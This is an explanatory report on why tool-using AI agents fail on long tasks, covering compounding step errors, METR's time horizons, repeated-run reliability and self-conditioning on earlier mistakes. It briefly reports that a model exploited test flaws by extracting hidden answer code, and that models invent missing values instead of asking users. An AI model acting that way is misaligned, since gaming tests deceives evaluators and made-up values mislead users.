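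| Both ranges | Fine-tuning on the same tool logs with YaRN and without it | Whether training removes the cost |

The first two comparisons would have to use identical weights, prompts and tools. Each model should first receive a fixed, correct history and produce only the next call, which measures its accuracy at each step without letting early mistakes affect later ones. Live sessions could then measure how many tasks the agent completes. The tests should lengthen the tool catalogue, the tool responses and the conversation separately, as LongFuncEval does. The scoring should distinguish unreadable calls, wrong functions and wrong arguments, and include a separate score for long identifiers.

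The test would also need to be large. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 87 percent takes about 1,800 independent calls per setting, or fewer if both settings run on the same tasks. LongFuncEval's catalogue experiment had 858 requests, and LOCA-bench has 75 tasks at each length. The experiment should include at least two model sizes, because the RULER scores that Tang and colleagues measured suggest that performance on short inputs could barely drop for an 8-billion-parameter model but drop severely for a much smaller one.

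## How small error rates add up over many steps

A test of single tool calls measures step accuracy, the share of steps an agent gets right given the state it was in. A traveller cares whether the whole booking is right, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures as task accuracy, the share of runs in which a model completes a given number of steps without a mistake. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this share falls below one half or another chosen level. The paper counts a step as correct if the model updates its current state correctly, even when that state was already wrong. An agent that correctly fills in a reservation for the wrong hotel can therefore have high step accuracy and still fail the task.

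Horizon length, the number of steps a task takes, has no fixed relation to context length, the number of tokens a model can attend to. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the first as a property of the task and the second as a property of the model. An agent that renames 2,000 files one at a time, while its software discards each result, takes 2,000 steps in a context of a few thousand tokens. A model that answers one question about an 800,000-token log takes a single step. YaRN may make the log fit in the model's context, but it doesn't directly help the agent rename files.

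### The formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes one step correctly with probability p, two with probability p·p, and n with probability pⁿ. To find the horizon length at a success level q, set pⁿ = q and take logarithms:

n = ln(q) / ln(p).

The table rounds the result up to a whole step.

| Step accuracy | Success after 100 steps | Horizon length, q = 0.5 | Horizon length, q = 0.9 |
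|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 13% | 35 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,932 | 1,054 |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time fails most 100-step tasks. Raising its accuracy by less than one point, to 99.9 percent, makes its 50 percent horizon (the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error) about ten times as long. For a per-step error rate e, this horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e). When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the horizon is about 0.69/e, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

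Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slowing progress on short benchmarks can hide rapid progress on long tasks. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the horizon, and raising it to 0.9975 doubles it again. They also had models look up numbers for listed words and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best. If accuracy was constant, those horizons correspond to 99.97 and 99.84 percent per step, a difference that would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark.

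The agent's horizon is just as sensitive to any step accuracy lost by switching on YaRN. A drop from 99 to 98 percent would halve the horizon, from 69 steps to 35. An experimenter would need about 2,300 independent calls per setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

### Visible and silent errors

A mistake often doesn't ruin the task, because tools reject many bad calls. If a traveller wants a hotel from 13 March and the agent swaps the day and the month, the booking service receives a date in month 13 and returns an error message, and the agent corrects the call. But if the traveller wants a hotel from 4 March, the same swap produces 3 April. The service accepts that date and returns real hotels and prices for the wrong night.

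Xu and colleagues formally describe a tool call as returning feedback, which may be an error code, and changing the state of the environment. The feedback for the impossible date gives the agent a reason to try again, while the feedback for the valid but wrong date looks exactly like that of a successful call.

Recovering from failed calls can greatly extend an agent's horizon. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.95 has a horizon of 14 steps. If every failed call returns an error message, does no harm and allows one retry with the same chance of success, a step fails 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time, and the horizon rises to 277 steps.

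If one failure in five is silent, each attempt is right 95 percent of the time, returns an error 4 percent of the time and goes wrong silently 1 percent of the time. Even with unlimited retries, the step ends in a silent error 1 time in 96, which limits the horizon to 67 steps. A check that exposed half the silent errors would roughly double that limit.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which models tended to invent a plausible value when a request left out a required one, instead of asking the user. These errors are silent because the tool cannot detect that the value was invented.

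The two kinds of error aren't perfectly separate. A payment call might time out after the service has taken the booking, so a retry would book twice. A silent error can still be corrected if the agent or the traveller notices "April" in the confirmation. For a real agent, p is best understood as the chance that a step leaves no lasting mistake, which depends on the tools as well as the model.

### Unequal steps and unequal tasks

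The assumption that per-step accuracy stays constant is also doubtful. In a version of the running-total task with one step per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its task accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 steps. With a constant per-step accuracy of 99 percent, that would not have happened until step 69. Sinha and colleagues found that per-step accuracy fell over the run, partly because the model's own mistakes were in its context. For such a model, the formula overestimates task accuracy if p is measured only on first steps.

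The formula can also underestimate success, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent never errs on half its tasks and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half, its average step accuracy is 0.99. For that average, the formula gives 50 percent success after 69 steps and 0.1 percent after 693. The actual rates would be 62 percent and 50 percent, because the agent never fails on the easy half.

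Both departures seem to occur in Zeng and colleagues' LOCA-bench results on office tasks with growing amounts of data. If the chance of a fatal mistake depended only on the amount of data, with a constant rate per unit of data, four times as much data would turn a success rate of A into A⁴, and 32 times as much would turn it into A³². The table applies this to the scores at 8,000 tokens.

| Model | 32K, formula | 32K, actual | 256K, formula | 256K, actual |
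|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 84.0 | 27 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 60.0 | under 1 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 40.0 | under 1 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 61.3 | under 1 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 matches the formula at 32K and then falls faster than it predicts, probably in part because its sessions overflowed its context window. The other three do far better than the formula predicts.

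One possible explanation is that some tasks are beyond a model at any context length. Suppose GPT-5.2 can't do a quarter of the tasks. Its score of 72 at 8K then means 96 percent success on the rest, and a constant error rate on those predicts overall scores of 64, 39 and 20 at 32K, 128K and 256K. The actual scores were 60.0, 38.7 and 21.3. The quarter was chosen to fit the scores, and the benchmark is small, so this is only a plausible account. But it shows how a nearly constant error rate can produce data that appear to contradict it.

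### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely come with a fixed number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. This differs from a horizon length in steps and from the time the agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

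METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. The agent normally gets six runs at each task. Researchers then fit a logistic curve for the agent's probability of success, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which it crosses 50 percent.

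| Model | METR's estimate published | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The two values for Claude come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last value comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate for the years since 2019.

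The trend is more certain than the individual values. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its suite then had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. The November update added much longer tasks.

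The time people take to complete tasks is another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. Cheating can also affect a result. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

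### The half-life reading

METR's results invite comparison with the formula for n steps. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, a task of length t succeeds with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/H),

where H is the 50 percent time horizon. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does, with H as the half-life. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this reading in 2025.

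If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a half-life of H, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of H and its 99 percent horizon only 1.4 percent. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours could do 13-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short.

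METR's 2025 paper, as Albayaydh and colleagues summarize it, found nearly 100 percent success on tasks that take people under about four minutes and less than 10 percent on those over about four hours. A half-life of one hour broadly fits these results, giving 95 percent success at four minutes and 6 percent at four hours.

A constant half-life fits the details less well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. With a half-life of 30 minutes, the success rate should fall from 95 percent to 50 percent over that range. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going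 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks of equal length can also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50 percent chance of success, all six runs would have given the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. A half-life can describe the average over a collection of tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular one.

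The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents used in OpenAI's own research work succeed on 46 percent of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. If a typical task takes three hours, the half-life (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) would be about 2.7 hours, and the 80 percent horizon (the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time) would be about 50 minutes. But a comparison in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) implies an 80 percent horizon at OpenAI of only about 12 minutes.

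As with GPT-5.2, the gap could be explained by some tasks being impossible for the agents at any length. If agents always fail one delegated task in six and face a constant hazard of failure on the rest, both of OpenAI's figures follow. Confirming this explanation would take more data, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two results.

Naam goes further and concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times Google's. But Naam reconstructed those estimates from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, so the ratios don't compare two direct measurements. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its agents did worse on messier ones. Few people on either side would dispute that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

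### Repeated runs

Tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs at the same task. If its chance of success in one run is c, pass^k for that task is c^k. The benchmark score is the average of c^k over all tasks. Unlike a single success rate, pass^k distinguishes an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks from one that completes every task half the time.

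This resembles pⁿ, but k counts whole attempts and n counts steps within one attempt. METR's description of GPT-5 is an example, if GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results.

| Measure | All tasks at 50% | A third each at 100%, 50% and 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 25% | 42% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least one success in 8 | 99.6% | 67% |

The last row is the better measure when someone can pick out the successful attempt, as with code that has good tests. A company whose agent handles thousands of similar refunds needs pass^k, because every customer gets one attempt.

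Experimenters can estimate pass^k without running each task in separate batches of k. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent. Squaring the observed 75 percent success rate gives 56 percent, but this method overestimates slightly on average.

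### How agents finish week-long tasks

A task that takes a person a week might take an agent 1,000 tool calls. To complete half of such tasks, the formula requires each call to have a 99.93 percent chance of leaving no *lasting* mistake. An agent can make errors more often than this if it repairs most of them. If one call in ten goes wrong, it has to repair 99.3 percent of those errors. This is easier in software than in most work, because compilers report errors and failing tests reveal remaining faults. METR's researchers attributed the growth in horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", together with better reasoning and tool use.

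An agent may also take fewer steps than the time a person needs for the task would suggest. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and that they need to look up fewer things.

An agent with a long time horizon can still be unreliable on long lists. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or models could share the work. An agent that solves 99 percent of such problems would have almost no chance of getting all 1,000 right, even if its time horizon were a week. The invoice-style lists that Willette and colleagues tested are this kind of work, in which no later step reveals an earlier mistake.

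People still correct some of the agents' mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, says its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention can correct a mistake that would otherwise have made the task fail, so those successes don't measure how long the agent could have worked alone.

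Errors of judgment are harder to repair because nothing like a failing test exposes them. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training explains some of this, since developers can reward a model automatically for correct code but not so easily for a good research direction. Another reason may be that errors of judgment are more likely to go unnoticed. A booking agent gets partial feedback, because the booking service rejects impossible dates but can't detect a valid date in the wrong month.

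## Telling length, propagated errors and self-conditioning apart

An agent may make a mistake at its fortieth step for any of three reasons. In a length effect, accuracy drops because the input is longer, even when everything in it is correct. In error propagation, the step goes wrong because it depends on an earlier wrong result. In self-conditioning, the model becomes more likely to err because its own earlier mistakes are in its context, whether or not the current step depends on them. These problems have different remedies, and a better position-encoding method could directly reduce only the length effect.

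Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel in New York, but the booking agent copies the identifier for Newark. The search returns hotels in Newark, and the agent correctly picks the cheapest one with a pool. The booking is wrong only because of the earlier mistake, so this is a propagated error. Now suppose the agent also miscopies a flight code, which has nothing to do with the hotel. If its earlier mistakes made this one more likely, the cause is self-conditioning. If it miscopied the code because 60,000 tokens of search results surround it, and would have done so even with no earlier mistakes, the cause is length.

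Experimenters can use two methods to tell whether failures come from length, propagated errors or self-conditioning. They can replace the agent's history with a correct one of the same length. They can also score each step from the value the agent holds, so that a correct update of a wrong total counts as correct.

| Cause | Accuracy with a correct history | Accuracy with the agent's own history, scored from the value it holds |
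|---|---|---|
| Length effect | Stays low | Low |
| Error propagation | Recovers | Normal |
| Self-conditioning | Recovers | Low |

A correct history can't separate propagation from self-conditioning, because it removes the mistakes that cause both. That takes the change in scoring.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues combined the two measurements in their running-total task. The prompt gives the model 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to the total and replies with only the new total. A step can count as accurate even if the old total was wrong, so propagated errors don't lower step accuracy. Length and self-conditioning are therefore the likely reasons for any decline.

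Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them. Accuracy declined slowly when the user supplied the numbers and the model kept a running total, and faster when the model also had to look up the numbers. On this combined task, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning made a mistake within 15 turns in most runs.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is a length effect. The largest models, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 fell even in these large models, and more so as the share of mistakes grew.

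Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why size did not reduce the effect.

The experiment is weak evidence about long contexts, though. Each turn contains one word and one number, so 100 turns probably use only a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the tool results in a booking session. The artificial mistakes may also differ from those a model makes by itself.

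The Qwen3 thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training rewards correct results more than plausible continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so mistakes had little chance to affect later answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which stayed in the history, did not give Gemma 3 models this benefit.

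For non-thinking models, a simpler remedy is to remove old answers from the context. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to a window of its most recent turns, and the model kept a correct total for longer as the window shrank. The result fits self-conditioning but can't prove it, because a smaller window contains fewer tokens as well as fewer mistakes.

They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning, mainly because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This is much weaker evidence than the altered histories, because nobody reran these sessions with the mistakes removed.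 A shopping agent that keeps rephrasing a useless search may be imitating its own failures, or it may be unable to come up with a better search.

### Later tests of self-conditioning

Experiments from 2026 confirm that earlier mistakes do harm, but they weaken the claim that thinking solves the problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the length and correctness of what a model had already written in a long answer. Longer text and more mistakes each lowered later accuracy when the other factor was held fixed. Mistakes throughout the answer had about twice the effect of mistakes in the last ten statements, so the harm doesn't come only from the most recent text.

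In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on tool calls. They compared the same decision after the original history and after a polluted one, keeping the latest request, the available tools and the correct next call unchanged. The polluted history made Qwen3-1.7B fail on 32.1 percent of the decisions it got right with the original, often because it reused a corrupted name or calling convention. Since the correct call was the same in both versions, an earlier wrong result did not force these errors. But the model is very small, and the errors in the polluted history were not necessarily ones it had made itself. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) also reports that agents' behaviour is sensitive to failures left in the history, in tests that fixed the state of the environment and the number of actions allowed.

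Mistakes in the context can also affect questions that a model normally answers well. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on individual problems with and without earlier errors. After ten errors, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on each problem had almost no correlation with its usual accuracy (−0.008), so it was hardly more likely to solve the problems it normally answered well than the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation after two errors was still 0.73, though on a different set of problems.

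The main challenge to the result on thinking comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. These are the percentages solved on ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each:

| Model | No attempt shown | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
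|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

Correct attempts in the prompt generally raised scores, so the extra text did not cause the losses. Accuracy stayed low on most tests even when the prompt labelled the attempt as wrong. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the models' solutions resembled the failed attempts more when those attempts were in the prompt than when they were not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less than the open models, although GPT-5 dropped about 5 points on the 2025 problems.

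The two studies can both be right about Qwen3-32B. In the running-total task, the old mistakes belonged to other steps, and the model could ignore them. Cheng and colleagues gave it a wrong solution to the problem it was working on and required it to read that solution. Another model had often written the solution, so this isn't strictly self-conditioning. An agent that retries a failed tool call also sees a wrong attempt at its current problem, so thinking may protect it less than the running-total result suggests.

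Errors can become more frequent without self-conditioning. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without thinking. For each one, the model updated a counter, added two numbers and reported whether it had seen the record's code before. The rate of first mistakes about repeated codes rose from 0.2 percent of steps before step 200 to 1.1 percent afterwards. When Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, the rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, so the model's own mistakes can't explain this increase. A second machine gave almost the same figures. However, five errors are very few, and the task became harder as codes accumulated and some repeats came from 300 steps back.

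### Correct history and own history in tool calls

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to chains of dependent tool calls. Each tool takes a whole number and uses constants the model never sees to calculate another. The model must choose the next tool based on whether the number is odd or even, and pass the number on. In one version, the model sees a correct history at every step, and in the other it continues from its own calls.

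The table shows the share of correct calls for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the expected share if a run can never recover from a mistake, calculated from the correct-history score p. In that case, call t is correct only if every call up to t is correct, which has probability pᵗ. The expected share over n calls is therefore the average of p, p², …, pⁿ.

| Calls in the task | Correct history | Own history | Own history, if no run recovers |
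|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.326 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.215 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.147 |

At six calls, the model's own mistakes reduced its accuracy by 69 percent relative to its accuracy with a correct history. The calculated values are close to the measured ones at every length, so error propagation alone can account for nearly all of the gap. Self-conditioning may have contributed, but this comparison shows no sign of it.

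The correct-history score also falls, from 0.700 to 0.543. Noorain and colleagues attribute this to the growing context, but that is doubtful because they report roughly the same number of errors at every step of the six-call tasks when the history was correct. If the growing context were the cause, the later steps should have had more errors.

### Why a fixed answer key hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues had hoped to estimate how often an agent recovers from a mistake, but found that they couldn't, because they had scored each call against a single correct sequence. Suppose the correct sequence of numbers is 40, 731, 208, and the agent chooses the wrong tool for 40 and gets 512. The next call counts as correct only if it contains 731, which the agent has never seen and can't calculate because the tool's constants are hidden. Every later call therefore counts as wrong, even if the agent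 follows the rule perfectly from 512 onwards.

None of the 580 wrong calls that were followed by another call was followed by a correct one. Chance matches would have produced only 0.0058 correct calls on average. Under this scoring, a model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have produced the same zeros as a model that never corrected any. The researchers still fitted a statistical model to the harm done by an earlier mistake. The fit passed all the usual checks, but it gave estimates of 0.92 and 0.73 for a quantity that the scoring had fixed at exactly 1.

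The problem also affects tests that compare calls with one reference answer, including some built on real services. A booking agent that notices it has chosen Newark by mistake can search for New York again and book the right hotel, but a scorer that requires a fixed sequence of calls may mark the extra search and everything after it as wrong. Checking the final booking would credit the recovery but wouldn't show where the run went wrong.

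Rescoring each call from the number the agent held solves part of the problem, and it needed no new runs because the researchers had saved every answer. Accuracy was lower after a mistake than before one, by 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 percent for Allam-2-7B. The 89 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 2 to 27 percent and 7 to 50 percent. These drops are the closest the study comes to measuring self-conditioning. They may overstate it, since calls after a mistake come later in a run and more often in tasks the model finds hard.

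Serval's experiment contains a pure case of propagation. In 20 runs, Serval changed one of the model's own counter values to 10 more than the true value at around step 100. In all 20, the model kept adding 1 to the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model would score zero on the counter for those steps against a fixed answer key, but would get full marks if each step were scored from the value it held.

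Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, separated new mistakes from inherited ones in another way. Their gpt-oss-120b agent calculated MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. When a run failed, they put its first wrong value into a program that computes MD5 exactly and calculated the fingerprint that this mistake alone would have produced. If that fingerprint matches the agent's answer, no other mistake affected the result. With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those were correct. That success rate would require about 99.75 percent accuracy per call, if accuracy were constant across calls. Another 71 runs with that provider never produced an answer, some of them because the researchers aborted them during development.

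The figures from Noorain and colleagues come from small samples. Their six-call samples contain 65 tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, 40 for Allam-2-7B and 12 to 28 for each larger model. Short tasks also make error propagation hard to detect. Six of the seven mistakes that Llama-3.3-70B made in four-call tasks came at the last call, when there were no later calls to affect. In the six-call tasks, its mistakes reduced its accuracy by 19 percent.

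The newest model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 calls from its own history. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, so by the horizon formula it might manage as few as 69 steps, or thousands. The heavy losses in the table therefore come from small, older models on a task they often fail at the first call.

### Step count and context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents fail because of the number of steps, and that context length is not the driver. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four tasks, the model receives a series of operations: changes to several account balances, reassignments of variables, or edits to a short string. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

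- **Natural:** one operation per turn, with the full history.
- **Compressed:** one operation per turn, with only recent turns and a carried-over state.
- **Padded:** all the operations in a single turn.

Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by 36 percent with the full history, 50 percent with the compressed history and 33 percent in a single turn. At those rates, a success rate of 80 percent at 2 operations would fall to 41 percent at 32 operations with the full history and 20 percent with the compressed one. Mittal reasons that if long contexts were the problem, shortening them should have helped.

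But the compressed version removes information as well as tokens. Mittal acknowledges that the agent loses the record of its own reasoning. The experiment also has no condition with the same number of steps and more text, since the padded version contains no filler despite its name.

Serval tested the effect of putting a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs with the added text and in none of the 20 runs without it. The number of steps was the same, so step count can't be the whole explanation. The prompts were only about 14 percent longer at step 100, so the interruption probably mattered more than the length.

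Mittal also found that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Self-conditioning could cause this, but propagated errors would produce the same decline if the scoring compared each step with the true state.

The fourth task is the most relevant to tool-calling agents. The model follows a hidden chain by inspecting one item at a time, and each inspection reveals where to go next. These are some of the success rates:

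| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two of these models improved at some point as the task got longer. Every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on 15 runs, and differences of a few runs mean little. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the maximum at two steps, but the full table shows seven. The stronger models' scores fell too far by 16 steps for the drop to be chance, but this doesn't identify a cause, because the study compared full and compressed histories only on the other three tasks. The models are also old, and none of the nine was near the frontier when the study appeared.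 DeepSeek-V3, for example, dates from 2024.

The study's projections are also unreliable. Mittal gives a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 for 8 steps and 0.24 for 100. With a constant reliability of 0.61, success after 8 steps would be 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent. A success rate of 0.42 after 8 steps requires a reliability of 0.90, and 0.24 after 100 steps requires 0.986. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce such figures, since the strong models would account for most of the successes over many steps, but the averages wouldn't describe an agent with a reliability of 0.61.

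### Why a shorter history helped in one study and hurt in another

The difference between the sliding window and Mittal's compressed history probably comes from what each removed. In the running sum, a new total depends only on the last total, the new word and the dictionary. Older answers are redundant, and some are wrong, so hiding them removes mistakes without losing needed information. In Mittal's account task, a balance may have last changed 20 turns ago. Once that turn is gone, the model has only the carried-over state and can't restore a balance that is missing or wrong there.

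*LEAD* (2026) supports this reading. It compared cutting the context with breaking the task into isolated steps, and found that isolating the steps did more to make long runs reliable.

The success rate of Pai and Xian's MD5 agent collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context. Putting the same text into ordinary messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 of the 196 calls. The Qwen3 thinking models also lost their earlier reasoning, but with no apparent harm. One likely reason is that each of their visible answers included the running total, whereas the MD5 agent had to rearrange four numbers between calls and relied on its reasoning to keep track of them. The models may also differ in what their histories contained during training.

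Serval directly tested whether stating the needed value helps. With irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in none when an exact reminder of the last count followed the irrelevant text each time, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less dependable. Of 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it. The experimenter supplied the correct count, which a working agent would have to get elsewhere.

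In the booking session, the flight results for the old date are like the old totals, because they are out of date and deleting them removes a possible source of error. The destination identifier is like the account balance, because a later hotel search needs it even if it hasn't come up for 30 turns.

### Correcting the history but not the world

In the running sum, the history is the only place an error is stored, so correcting the history removes it. An agent's mistakes also change databases, calendars and bookings. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the history disagrees with such records in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 saved sessions in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each one with four versions of the history. The wrong value stayed in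 the plan every time. The score is the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end.

| History | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note naming the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Runs with the rewritten history did worse than runs with the original, even though the rewritten history contained the correct value and no sign of a mistake. A model that reads it has no reason to go back and repair the plan, but that can't fully explain the loss. About two thirds of the loss fell on entries other than the rewritten one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that part. Many runs also used up their limit of 24 steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

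A second experiment also varied the state of the database. After an agent had changed the database, the researchers either kept the change or undid it, then showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. When they undid the change, task completion was 28 percent after a false report of success, compared with 45 percent after a true report of failure. When they kept it, completion was 49 percent after a true report of success, compared with 38 percent after a false report of failure.

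A live test of the three causes therefore has to correct the environment as well as the transcript. If the agent has reserved a room in Newark, the experimenters have to cancel the reservation and remove it from the history. Otherwise they are measuring how the model responds to a history that doesn't match the environment.

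## Shortening or checking the agent's history

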